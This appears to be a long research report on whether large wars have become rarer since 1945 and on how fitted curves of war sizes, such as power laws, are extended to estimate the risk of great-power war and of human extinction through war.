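Six of the eleven events since 1500 are famines, and past famines may no longer be a good guide to future ones. Our World in Data shows that the global death rate from famine fell to very low levels in the second half of the twentieth century. If that lasts, the other five events give a rate of about 1% a year, half of Steinhardt's figure. But the famine researcher Alex de Waal warns that future famines will depend largely on war. If a war destroyed harvests or cut off food imports, a compiler might list the resulting deaths under famine, and a rate based only on wars would omit them.

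## Tests of whether large wars have become rarer

A base rate taken from centuries of war is useful only if the risk today resembles the risk in the past. No war since 1945 has killed 1% of humanity, and no two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Scholars call the years since 1945 the Long Peace and disagree about whether it reflects a lasting change or luck. If the risk of large wars has fallen, a rate based on the whole record is too high; otherwise, a rate based only on the years since 1945 is too low.

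### Lasting decline or constant risk

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "Long Peace" in 1986, but he did not mean that war had ended. In *After the Hemoclysm*, a working paper on the decline of war, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel recount that Gaddis was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war despite four decades of arms races, limited wars and civil violence.

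Scholars who think the risk of large wars has fallen give different reasons and dates. The political scientist John Mueller argues that war lost its respectability. Before the First World War, serious writers in Europe and North America routinely praised war as noble and cleansing and dismissed peace as decadent, but after 1918 hardly anyone did. In 1990 Mueller wrote that war was "apparently becoming obsolete, at least in the developed world" (quoted in Spagat 2023, *The Decline of Conventional War*). Steven Pinker sees a further decline after the Cold War, which he calls the "New Peace". Azar Gat, who studies the history of war, traces the decline back many centuries and points out that the great powers also had two long periods of peace in the nineteenth century. Pinker still accepts that a war killing 100 million people is possible, calling it extremely unlikely but "not astronomically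 unlikely".

Bear Braumoeller and the computer scientist Aaron Clauset accept that battle deaths have fallen since World War II, but think luck could explain the decline. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) starts from a model that Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s, in which wars begin at random at a constant average rate and the size of each is a random draw from the same fat-tailed distribution. This process is stationary, meaning that its underlying rates never change, but long quiet periods are still normal.

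Clauset allows that something may have changed since 1945, but argues that any change cannot have been dramatic and that efforts to prevent large wars haven't yet altered the record enough to show whether they work. Braumoeller also gives a reason to expect continuity: states still compete over rival international orders with no world government above them.

### What a test can detect

Most tests assume that the risk of large wars stayed constant, then calculate the chance of a record at least as peaceful as the one since 1945. By convention, a chance below 5% counts as evidence against constant risk. A higher chance means the record is compatible with constant risk, but doesn't show that the risk was constant.

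With the very largest wars, almost any record is compatible with it. A list of wars by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch has 362 that began between 1816 and 1945. Two of them, the world wars, were at least as large as World War I. The list has another 212 wars up to 2007, none of that size. If the proportion had stayed the same, the chance of this would be:

(1 − 2/362)^212 = 31%

An absence of further world wars would therefore be unsurprising if the risk had stayed constant, and it would look the same if the risk had fallen to zero.

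Including smaller wars provides more data, but still not much. Spagat and colleagues simulated histories in which the rate of new wars fell, and counted how often a standard test detected the fall. For wars above the median size, the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall. It would usually miss a fall of 10% or 20% even if it included wars of every size.

Pooling data from a long period can also hide a recent change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb that covered almost two thousand years and found no change in the timing or size of wars. The Cirillo and Taleb dataset is unpublished, so other researchers cannot check it, and their study did not compare the periods before and after a particular date. If a coin lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30% of the time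 for the next 65, the expected total is about 270 heads, or 48%, which looks like the result of a fair coin. A test of the last 65 flips alone would probably reveal the change.

A researcher who notices that large wars were less frequent after 1945, and then tests for a change at that date, has used the data to choose the date. A calculation that ignores this underestimates how likely chance alone was to produce such a difference.

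### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset used COW's 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates of the 95 wars but drawing each war's size at random from the real list. In 62% of these histories, some period at least as long as the Long Peace had as few large wars. A period as violent as 1914–39, when ten large wars began, appeared in 11%.

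The 62% is high partly because the quiet period could fall anywhere in the 181 years. Fixing the period in advance is a stricter test. The full record has 24 large wars, so a constant rate would produce about 8.5 in 64 years, and the Poisson chance of five or fewer is 15%. At the pre-1940 rate, the expected number is 10.4 and the chance is about 5%. The 5% exaggerates the evidence for a decline, because the quiet period begins just after an exceptionally violent one and researchers chose it knowing how few large wars it contained, but the Long Peace is still more surprising than the 62% suggests.

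Clauset estimated that if large wars continued at their post-war pace, the pattern would take about 100 years from 2003 to become statistically significant. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. Forecasters can still learn something before then, because if a hundred peaceful years would be strong evidence of a change, fifty would already be fairly good evidence.

### Braumoeller's three measures

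In *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller tested for changes in how often conflicts start, how many people they kill and how large a share of the fighting countries' populations they kill. To measure how often conflicts start, Braumoeller used the weighted count of two-sided clashes described earlier, with an algorithm to search for years when the rate shifted by more than chance would explain. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to about its level in the late nineteenth century.

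Braumoeller found no year since 1815 for which the wars before and after it differed significantly in severity or intensity. This result is broader than Clauset's because it covers three kinds of change. However, the tests of severity and intensity have the same difficulty with rare events, so they could easily have missed a real fall in the risk of the largest wars.

Both researchers also relied on COW's interstate data, which make the nineteenth century look too peaceful. COW recognised only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, while a list with looser criteria has about 135. COW's interstate list starts just after the Napoleonic Wars and, as Spagat and colleagues point out, has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. A comparison that leaves out much of the earlier violence will tend to miss a later decline.

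### Letting the data choose the date

A change-point study estimates which date best divides the record. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort used this approach on Clauset's 95 wars in a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo and reached partly different conclusions. His best estimate for the dividing date was 1965, during the Vietnam War. According to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, the post seemed to make Pinker reconsider dating the Long Peace from World War II.

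The full study, by Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, moved the most likely date to 1950. Clauset had compared counts of wars above a high threshold, but this study modelled the sizes of all 95. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, give the formula for the share of wars with z battle deaths or fewer:

F(z) = [x^θ ÷ (1 + x^θ)]^α, where x = (z − 1,000) ÷ μ

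Here μ sets the general scale of wars, θ controls how quickly very large wars become rarer as size increases, and α adjusts the shape of the distribution among smaller wars. The researchers let all three change at an unknown date, then measured how well each possible date fitted the data. After the change, the median war was smaller and extreme wars were less common.

The date is uncertain, and 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates. Cunen and Hjort tried to narrow it down by adding the frequency of the word "anti-war" in millions of books, an idea from Pinker. After 1914, the word's use changed most clearly around 1962, and combining it with the war data gave 1965. But this assumes that the word's use and battle deaths changed at the same time, which the researchers call a strong assumption, so the word data adds little to the evidence from the wars.

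Nygård and colleagues used more of the information in the data than Clauset did, which helps explain why they found a change. But information about ordinary wars is less relevant to catastrophe. A fall in the size of typical wars could account for much of the improvement in fit, and the estimate for extreme wars still depends on very few cases. The model also describes the size wars reach once they start, so it cannot show whether wars start less often.

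Fagan and colleagues allowed for several changes and did not assume a particular distribution. Their method divides the sequence of wars into segments, measures how well the segments describe the data, and applies a penalty for each extra division. The method mistakes random clusters for changes if the penalty is too small and misses real changes if it is too large. The researchers tested many versions on artificial wars with known change points, and most versions placed the changes inaccurately or found too many. They therefore combined two penalty rules and trusted a date most when both rules produced it.

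They applied the method to COW's wars of every type and to Gleditsch's list, using both raw deaths and deaths divided by world population. The clearest changes came around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, with others around the 1830s and 1994. The exact dates varied with the data. The method found no change in COW's wars between non-state groups, so it does not find turning points in every set of wars.

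The changes around 1910 and 1950 support a different reading of the Long Peace: the first half of the twentieth century may have been unusually violent, and the years since 1950 a return to something more normal. The 1950 change would then be a good reason to discount the rate from 1910 to 1950, but not to assume that war is rarer now than in the nineteenth century. Fagan and colleagues used dates only to put the wars in order, so a long gap between two wars did not affect the result.

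The University of York's headline, *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020), overstates the study's findings. The study says it does not try to prove or disprove any particular thesis, and it did not test for gradual change.

### Deaths or a share of humanity

Dividing deaths by world population can change the result even when the wars and the method stay the same. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) used 570 wars from Gleditsch's list, including civil wars, and considered every year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible change point. For each year and size threshold, it took the proportion of earlier wars above the threshold as a starting estimate, then updated it with the later wars. The "probability of decline" is how often a random draw from the updated estimate is lower than one from the starting estimate.

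For raw battle deaths, this probability of decline, averaged over the nine size thresholds, never rose above 0.37. Every war on the list meets the lowest threshold, 1,000 deaths, so the probability of decline there is always zero. Leaving it out would raise the peak to about 0.42, which is still no evidence of a decline. When deaths were divided by world population, the average rose above 0.66 in 1940, stayed there, and was highest for a change in 1947. After that date, for most thresholds, wars above the threshold made up only about half the share of all wars that the earlier record predicted.

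A study by Spagat and van Weezel (2020) shows the same sensitivity. It tested only two start dates for a decline, 1945 and 1950. Spagat and colleagues report that it found evidence of a decline from 1950, but only for deaths per 100,000 of world population. The evidence for 1945 was much weaker because two of the largest wars on the list, the Korean War and the second phase of the Chinese Civil War, began between those dates. Using 1950 puts both wars in the earlier, more violent period.

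Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because it assumes that every extra person adds equally to the violence, wherever they live. Under that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen larger. World population has grown so much that this adjustment nearly always produces a decline, even if wars have not changed.

Supporters of adjusting for population reply with Pinker's argument that the share of people killed measures each person's risk. That risk can fall while the number of deaths stays the same, so a forecaster should use the results that match the threshold in the question. Using the more reassuring population-adjusted results for a fixed threshold of a million deaths would understate the risk.

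### A longer list of wars

*After the Hemoclysm* uses a newer dataset, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. A war needs at least 500 battlefield deaths to be included, but the sides do not have to be recognised states. This brings in many colonial wars, the Napoleonic Wars and civil wars such as those in the United States, Russia and China.

In COW's interstate data, wars began about half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, but in Project Mars, a longer list, they began nearly twice as often. In Project Mars, about 1.34 wars began each year between 1800 and 1950. At that rate, about 82 would be expected in the next 61 years. There were 49, and the probability of so few if the rate had not changed is less than 1 in 10,000.

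The evidence of a decline is weaker for larger wars. Among wars that killed more than the median of 4,178 soldiers, about 40 were expected after 1950 and 28 occurred. The probability of a count that low was about 3%. For the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a decline in raw numbers.

The largest wars in the dataset, those with more than 100,000 soldiers killed, occurred about once every 15 years both before and after 1950, with ten in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the 61 years after. The rate after 1950 is about half that of 1900–1950 but about double that of the nineteenth century. So the best evidence that war has declined is mostly about wars too small to matter for a forecast of catastrophe. Measuring deaths as a share of population gives a stronger result, with good evidence of a decline even for wars equivalent to several hundred thousand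 soldiers killed today.

Counting only soldiers killed in action may hide part of the decline in war deaths. Project Mars counts about 100,000 such deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, but tens of millions of people died in all. Disease killed far more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before World War II. Because deaths from disease have fallen greatly, total war deaths may have declined more than battle deaths.

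Spagat and colleagues also offer a historical reason for choosing 1950. The Korean War nearly became nuclear, both sides failed to conquer the whole country, and the superpowers learned to keep their conflicts limited. The political scientist Robert Jervis called the war a turning point in 1980, long before the statistical studies. But he also linked it to high American defence budgets, large armies in Europe and commitments to fight communism worldwide. Those changes do not clearly imply a lower risk of a very large war, even if they came with more restraint.

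### How much depends on the definition

The table groups the studies by the wars and the measure of size they used.

| Study | Wars | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 interstate wars | Battle deaths | Consistent with constant risk |
| Braumoeller | Interstate clashes and wars | Clashes per relevant pair, severity, intensity | No lasting decline |
| Nygård and colleagues | The same 95 interstate wars | Battle deaths | Smaller wars after about 1950 |
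| Fagan and colleagues | Wars of all types, two lists | Battle deaths, raw and by population | Changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994 |
| van Weezel | 570 interstate and civil wars | Battle deaths | Probability of decline at most 0.37 |
| van Weezel | The same 570 wars | Deaths by world population | Probability above 0.66 from 1940 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | Interstate and civil wars | Deaths by world population | Decline after 1950, weaker evidence for 1945 |
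| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional wars | Soldiers killed | Fewer wars after 1950, but no clear fall among the largest quarter |
| Spagat and colleagues | The same 252 wars | Soldiers killed by world population | Decline even among very large wars |

Definitions account for more of the disagreement than methods do. Van Weezel's two results come from the same wars and the same calculation, and differ only because one divides by population. Replacing COW's interstate wars with Project Mars reverses the trend in how often wars begin, before any statistical test. The clearest effect of method is the difference between the results of Clauset and those of Nygård and colleagues, who used the same 95 wars and the same measure. Even that difference arises partly because Clauset counted large wars while Nygård and colleagues modelled wars of every size.

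### A forecast of great-power war

None of these studies isolates wars between great powers, which matter most for many AI forecasts. About two of the roughly fifty interstate wars in a century, or 4%, are between great powers, so their rate could fall sharply without much effect on the overall trend. Clauset raises the possibility that peace among the European powers coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, keeping the global rate steady.

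Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on great-power conflict, gave some weight to each hypothesis because of the uncertainty. Under the constant-risk hypothesis, a great-power war has a 2% chance of starting each year, and the chance of none in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 is 0.98^77, or 21%. Under what Clare calls a "durable peace", the yearly risk is 80% lower, or 0.4%, and the chance of none over the same period is 0.996^77, or 73%.

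Before considering the 77 years of peace, Clare put 65% on constant risk and 35% on durable peace. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how well the hypothesis predicted the peace:

Constant risk: 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.137

Durable peace: 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.257

Constant risk accounts for 0.137 of the combined 0.394, or 35%, and durable peace for the other 65%. The starting probabilities have therefore swapped places. Over the 77 years to 2100, the chance of at least one great-power war is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace:

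0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27% = 45%

Clare also tried other starting probabilities, which gave results from 35% to 55%. The calculation is at least as sensitive to assumptions about how much safer a durable peace would be and whether the Korean War counts.

| Assumption | Chance of a great-power war by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Clare's main estimate | 45% |
| Starting probability of constant risk is 40% | 35% |
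| Starting probability of constant risk is 80% | 55% |
| Durable peace lowers the yearly risk by 50%, not 80% | 65% |
| Durable peace lowers the yearly risk by 95%, not 80% | 29% |
| Korean War counts as one great-power war since 1945 | 65% |

The Korean War has such a large effect because American and Chinese troops fought each other in it. Whether China was already a great power in 1950 is debatable. If it was, the Long Peace had one great-power war in its first decade, and constant risk predicts that record better than durable peace does. Starting the count in 1953 avoids this question and gives 46%, but means choosing a date just after a war, as Spagat and van Weezel did with 1950.

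The assumed 80% reduction is hard to support with measurements. Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that moving from very low to very high economic interdependence reduces the risk of a deadly dispute between two countries by 32%, and trade was at record levels just before World War I. Democracies rarely fight each other, but that cannot explain peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear deterrence would have to account for most of the rest, which is plausible, although India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons.

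Clare also acknowledges that people developed many of the arguments for a durable peace after seeing the peace. A forecaster who finds those arguments convincing and then also updates on the 77 years may be using the same evidence twice, which would make 45% too low. However, five Samotsvety forecasters gave a direct great-power conflict this century only a 23.5% chance, after considering how nuclear weapons have changed the incentives to fight.

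A figure around 45% is a reasonable starting point for forecasting any great-power war, but it should come with a range at least as wide as the one in the table. It should not be used as the probability of a catastrophe, because a war as deadly as the Korean War, which had about 540,000 to 720,000 battle deaths according to Project Mars, would count as a great-power war.

### What the wars since 2022 change

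Even Project Mars ends in 2011, so none of these tests includes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion showed that large wars between states still happen, but it has little effect on the estimates for great-power war, because Russia has not fought another great power directly. Three more years without a great-power war, from 2023 to 2025, would lower Clare's probability that the risk has stayed constant only from 35% to 34%.

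The war in Ukraine matters more for Clauset's comparison, since its battle deaths are far above his threshold of 26,625. About 2.9 large interstate wars should have begun between 2004 and 2025 at the average rate for the whole record, and about 1.7 at the slower post-war rate. If Ukraine was the only one, the slower rate is about twice as likely as the average rate to produce that result. If there had been none, the slower rate would have been more than three times as likely to produce it. The evidence therefore still favors a decline, but less strongly than it would have without Ukraine. The record number of interstate conflicts in 2025 adds little, because most were far too small to count as large wars.

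Recent reviews have not settled the dispute. *Is War in Decline?* (Fazal, 2025) concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general may not have. In *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025), sixteen researchers debated an article by Gat.

The Project Mars results allow a test by 2031, sooner than Clauset's hundred years. Using their lower estimates of deaths, Spagat and colleagues calculated that four wars in the largest quarter would have to begin between 2012 and 2031 to prevent a statistically significant decline in that group. By March 2023 they thought the war in Ukraine had almost certainly qualified. The war in Tigray probably does too, and Sudan's current war may be a third. One or two more by 2031 would leave the evidence for a decline in large wars as inconclusive as it was in 2011.

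## Models of the largest wars and their extension to human extinction

World War II, the deadliest interstate war in COW's data, had about 17 million battle deaths. A war with 8 billion would be about 480 times larger, so researchers can't estimate its rate by counting past wars. Instead, they fit a curve to the sizes of recorded wars and extend it to larger wars. The resulting estimate depends heavily on the curve. Using COW's data, Stephen Clare's figures imply a yearly risk of human extinction through war of about 1 in 8,000, while Vasco Grilo's preferred estimate, from the same data, is about 1 in 16 trillion.

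### How a power law extends the record

Most of this work uses a power law, in which the density of wars of size x is proportional to x^−α above some minimum size, xmin. Adding up the density for all wars of at least size x gives the survival function, the chance that a war gets at least that large:

P(size ≥ x) = (x ÷ xmin)^−(α − 1)

If α is 1.5, the chance of reaching 10 million deaths is 10^−0.5, or about 32%, of the chance of reaching 1 million. The same ratio applies to each further tenfold increase in deaths, so a power law fitted to wars that killed thousands also gives a probability for wars that would kill billions.

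The same property makes the mean infinite if α is 2 or less. If α is 1.5, wars that kill between 10 and 100 million people are about a third as common as wars that kill between 1 and 10 million, but ten times as deadly, so they add about three times as much to the mean. Each further tenfold range adds about three times as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. If α is above 2, each range adds less than the one before, and the mean is xmin × (α − 1) ÷ (α − 2).

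The average death toll in any real list of wars is finite but unstable. Clauset illustrates the pattern with the heights of Americans. If they followed a power law with the same average as real heights, 1.7 metres, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

### Small differences in the exponent

Published estimates of α for wars are all below 2. Rani Martin, who worked with Clare on how large wars could get, reviewed six papers and a book and found values from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives about 1.5 to 1.7, depending on the dates and types of war. Estimates also vary by database. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) estimated 1.54 from PRIO's battle deaths for 1946–2008, 1.63 from COW's wars of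 all types since 1816, and 1.64 from UCDP's data for 1989–2014.

These differences look minor, but they have a large effect on the risk of extinction. Suppose that every war has at least 1,000 deaths and that extinction means 8 billion, which is 8 million times as many. The chance that a given war gets that large is:

α = 1.35: 8,000,000^−0.35 = 0.4%

α = 1.74: 8,000,000^−0.74 = 0.0008%

If a war starts every two years, 38.5 wars would start in 77 years. The chance that at least one causes extinction is then about 14% with the lower exponent, 0.3% with the mean exponent of 1.60, and 0.03% with the higher exponent.

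The example simplifies xmin, which researchers usually estimate together with α. Clauset's fit has an α of 1.53 and covers only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, because the sizes of smaller wars don't follow a power law. Combining an exponent from one fit with a minimum from another can produce a curve that matches the record badly. COW's 95 wars include one the size of World War II, but with a minimum of 1,000, an α of 1.35 predicts about three and an α of 1.74 predicts 0.07.

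Most of the disagreement in the example is therefore about how often a war reaches the size of World War II, which we can partly estimate from the record. Among wars that do, the chance of reaching 8 billion deaths is 12% with the lower exponent and 1% with the higher. These figures still differ by a factor of about 11, but that is down from nearly 500.

Theory also gives some support for a power law. *Toward a Unified Understanding* reports that the sizes of individual events within a war follow steeper power laws, with exponents around 2.5. The paper's artificial wars, generated by adding up such events, had total sizes with exponents in the range seen for real wars. This may explain the pattern among recorded wars, but it gives no reason to think the pattern continues to wars hundreds of times their size.

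### Capping deaths at the world's population

A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll is finite, whatever the value of α. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into their estimate. They compiled a list of 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting soldiers and civilians, and scaled each toll to the world population of 2015. The list includes the killings under Stalin and Mao.

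The statistical tools for fat tails work best on quantities with no upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before fitting a curve. If Y is a conflict's scaled toll, L the minimum toll and H the world population, the stretched value is:

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) ÷ (H − L)]

The transformation barely changes small death tolls. With a population of 7.2 billion, a toll of 70 million becomes 70.3 million, while a toll of 3.6 billion, half the population, becomes 5 billion, and a toll of 99% of the population becomes 33 billion. As the actual toll Y approaches the whole population, the transformed toll Z goes to infinity.

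They then fitted the stretched values with a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible curve that has theoretical support for modelling data above a high threshold. A positive shape parameter, ξ, gives the curve a power-law tail, and a negative one gives it a hard upper limit. Finally, they converted the fitted curve back to real deaths and calculated its mean, which they call the "shadow" mean because it includes conflicts that the curve allows but that have not happened.

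For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the observed mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. Across all the paper's thresholds, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88, and its main claim is that the shadow mean is "at least 1.5 times" the observed one. A version of the study in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) instead has "at least three times". The table compares the two versions at the thresholds they share, with means in millions of scaled deaths.

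| Minimum scaled deaths | 2015: observed mean | 2015: shadow mean | 2015: ratio | 2020: observed mean | 2020: shadow mean | 2020: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 15.2 | 36.8 | 2.4 | 13.4 | 47.4 | 3.5 |
| 500,000 | 28.8 | 56.5 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 82.6 | 3.3 |

The 2020 version has a fatter tail, with a ξ of 1.88 instead of 1.59, which raises the shadow mean. Its observed means are lower, probably in part because it splits any conflict longer than 25 years into several events, so the Mongol conquests no longer count as one enormous war. The 2015 paper had considered such a split and called the choice of 25 years arbitrary. Some death tolls also differ. The 2015 paper's middle estimate for the An Lushan revolt is 13 million, while the 2020 version mentions 26 million.

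Taleb's exponents look much lower than other estimates only because they follow a different convention. Taleb's α is 1 ÷ ξ, the exponent of the survival function, which is one less than the exponent of the density. Taleb's 0.53 corresponds to a density exponent of 1.53, the same as Clauset's estimate, and the 2015 figure of 0.63 corresponds to 1.63. A forecaster who put 0.53 into the formula for the density would get a meaningless result.

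The shadow mean corrects an error in the average of past wars, which leaves out the rare wars larger than any so far. With a fat tail, those can matter more than all the others. However, the size of the correction depends on the curve's shape far beyond the data. When Z equals the whole world population, Y is about 63% of it. An uncapped power law would give some probability to wars with more deaths than there are people, and the transformation moves all of it to wars that kill between 63% and 100% of humanity. With the 2015 parameters, such wars contribute roughly a third of the shadow mean, although the deadliest event in the dataset, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of humanity.

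The estimated mean also depends on how a researcher imposes the cap. In the 2020 version, the observed mean for conflicts with at least 10,000 deaths is about 9 million deaths. The stretched scale gives a mean of 31 million, while cutting the curve off at the world population gives 19 million. The cut-off gives a lower mean because it discards wars that would kill more people than exist, whereas the stretched scale moves them just below the limit.

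Cirillo and Taleb checked whether errors in the record could have produced the fat tail. They removed up to a tenth of the conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the trials. This is good evidence that missing or misreported wars do not explain the result, but it cannot show whether the curve holds for wars larger than those on the list. In his version, Taleb notes a misfit among the largest wars, where the curve predicts wars larger than World War II and the An Lushan revolt. He interprets this to mean that a larger war may come soon. An equally good explanation is that the real tail falls faster than the curve, and two events are too few to decide between these explanations.

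### A war with a billion battle deaths

Clauset used the power law to estimate how long the world would wait for a war with a billion battle deaths, 60 times as many as World War II. Clauset's published parameters show roughly how this works. About 54% of interstate wars are in the part of the record that follows the power law, so the chance that a new war reaches a billion is:

(51 ÷ 95) × (1,000,000,000 ÷ 7,061)^−0.53 = 0.1%

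A new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, so the yearly chance of such a war is about 0.05%. At that rate, the chance of at least one passes 50% after about 1,300 years. Clauset's full calculation, which refits the model many times to allow for uncertainty, gives a median of 1,339 years, which implies a 4% chance over 77 years.

Nautilus' *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, an interview with Clauset, reports a 5% chance that the war comes in under 400 years and a 95% chance that it comes within 11,000. A constant yearly risk with a median wait of 1,339 years would instead give about a 19% chance within 400 years. The reported range more likely describes uncertainty about the typical wait, since small changes in α greatly alter that wait. A forecaster who took the 5% literally would understate the near-term risk that the model implies.

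Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should use such figures as predictions. The calculation assumes that the process behind wars has not changed since 1823 and will not change, and the tests of the Long Peace could neither confirm nor rule that out. Clauset also used the result to show that the process cannot always have been the same, because human history is long enough that a billion-death war would probably have happened by now. For most of that history the world had fewer than a billion people, so the risk of very large wars must have depended on conditions that later changed and could change again in either direction.

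### From Braumoeller's parameters to extinction

In *Only the Dead*, Bear Braumoeller extended the extrapolation to human extinction, using a power law fitted to battle deaths. Braumoeller estimated that a given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as World War II and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. Clare and Martin applied these probabilities to a rate of one new war every two years. The chance by 2100 would then be about 18% for a war at least twice as deadly as World War II and about 1.2% for an extinction-level war.

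Clauset's parameters give nearly the same result, 3.3 in 10,000 per war. The agreement shows that the arithmetic is sound and that the two exponents are close, but it is not evidence that a power law is the right curve, because both researchers fitted one to COW's wars.

Both figures are also based on 8 billion battle deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction, which would raise the chance by about 44% with an α of 1.53. The increase is modest because doubling a war's size makes little difference to its probability under a power law. Clare's own estimate for this century was just under 1%, after also allowing for the possibility that war has become less likely since 1945.

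Clare and Martin then questioned the use of a power law. Only two of the studies Martin reviewed had compared it with other distributions. Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman tested it against four alternatives in 2009, and Rafael González-Val tested it against a lognormal distribution in 2015. Both studies found alternatives that also fitted COW's wars well, and Clauset and colleagues found no reason to prefer the power law.

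In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. A lognormal can look like a power law over a wide range of sizes, but it eventually bends downwards, so enormous wars are much less likely than under a power law. Adjusting deaths for population can change which distribution fits better. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) found that a lognormal gave the best overall fit in one comparison, although a power law could still describe the largest conflicts. The power law fitted clearly better after the population adjustment, but the adjustment mainly affected small, early wars, so it provides little evidence about the largest ones.

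Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure to stop fighting grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that a very large war becomes too complex to manage. Their evidence was that the deadliest tenth of international wars had a different power-law exponent from the rest, but that tenth contained only 13 wars. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours argued more simply that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% of humanity.

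Clare and Martin were not fully convinced by the first two explanations. They thought technology probably limited nineteenth-century wars, but that nuclear weapons, biological weapons and military AI may have removed that limit. This is a reason not to rule out extinction, but it doesn't support any particular exponent, because nearly all the wars used to estimate the exponent were fought without those weapons.

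### Grilo's 111 curves

Grilo suspected that the power law had greatly overstated the risk, and tested this with COW's data on yearly combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, including deaths from disease and starvation. Grilo expressed the deaths as a share of world population and kept the worst tenth of years, those above 0.0153%, with a maximum of 0.15%. Grilo then fitted all 111 types of distribution in a widely used software library to the logarithms of these shares.

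The power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction per year, close to the 0.0124% implied by Clare's estimate. The generalised Pareto distribution gave exactly zero, because the fitted version had an upper limit on deaths that fell short of extinction. Grilo's preferred figure, 6.36 × 10^−14, is the median of the estimates from the 100 curves that fitted best.

Goodness of fit did little to narrow the range. Grilo measured it by R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. The power law scored 99.7% and the generalised Pareto 99.8%. In all, 102 curves scored at least 99.7%, and their estimates of the yearly risk of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7%.

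Grilo also had to convert combatant deaths into total deaths. The preferred estimate assumes that combatants make up half of the dead. The table shows the yearly chance under three assumptions about that share, again using the median of the best 100 curves.

| Combatants as a share of all deaths | War kills at least 1% of humanity in a year | War kills at least 10% | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
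| 10% | 1 in 45 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 16 trillion |
| 90% | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 625 million | 1 in 450 trillion |

A common rule of thumb is that combatants make up half of war deaths, in which case extinction requires combatant deaths equal to 50% of humanity. If combatants are only a tenth of the dead, the threshold falls to 10%, the curve has to be extended less far beyond the data, and the estimated risk is about 14,000 times higher. In World War II, combatants were about a quarter of the dead. Grilo calculated that all combatant deaths worldwide from 1996 to 2003 came to 14% of the yearly toll attributed to the Congo wars. Combatants would probably be an even smaller share of the dead in a war that threatened everyone, since most people are civilians.

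### Does a close fit reveal the tail?

Clauset, who commented on a draft, objected that a high R-squared does not indicate a good fit for fat-tailed data. Clauset recommended first testing which distributions are statistically plausible, then treating the plausible ones as a group and refitting them to resampled data. Grilo agreed that a more thorough analysis would be worthwhile, but kept the median, having no prior reason to favour particular distributions.

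Clauset's objection is strong, and the small sample makes it stronger. A tenth of 199 years is only about 20 data points. Grilo grouped them into a histogram with as many bars as the square root of the number of points, which would be four or five, and measured R-squared against the heights of the bars. Every curve had at least two adjustable parameters, and many had more. Almost any flexible curve can pass close to four or five bars, so an R-squared of 99.7% hardly distinguishes one curve from another.

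Vasco Grilo's later analysis of Brecke's conflict data since 1400 supports Clauset's point. The generalised Pareto had a higher R-squared than the power law (0.70 against 0.64) but visibly fit the data much worse. The generalised Pareto gave a 0.035% yearly risk of extinction and the power law gave zero, the reverse of the result with COW's data.

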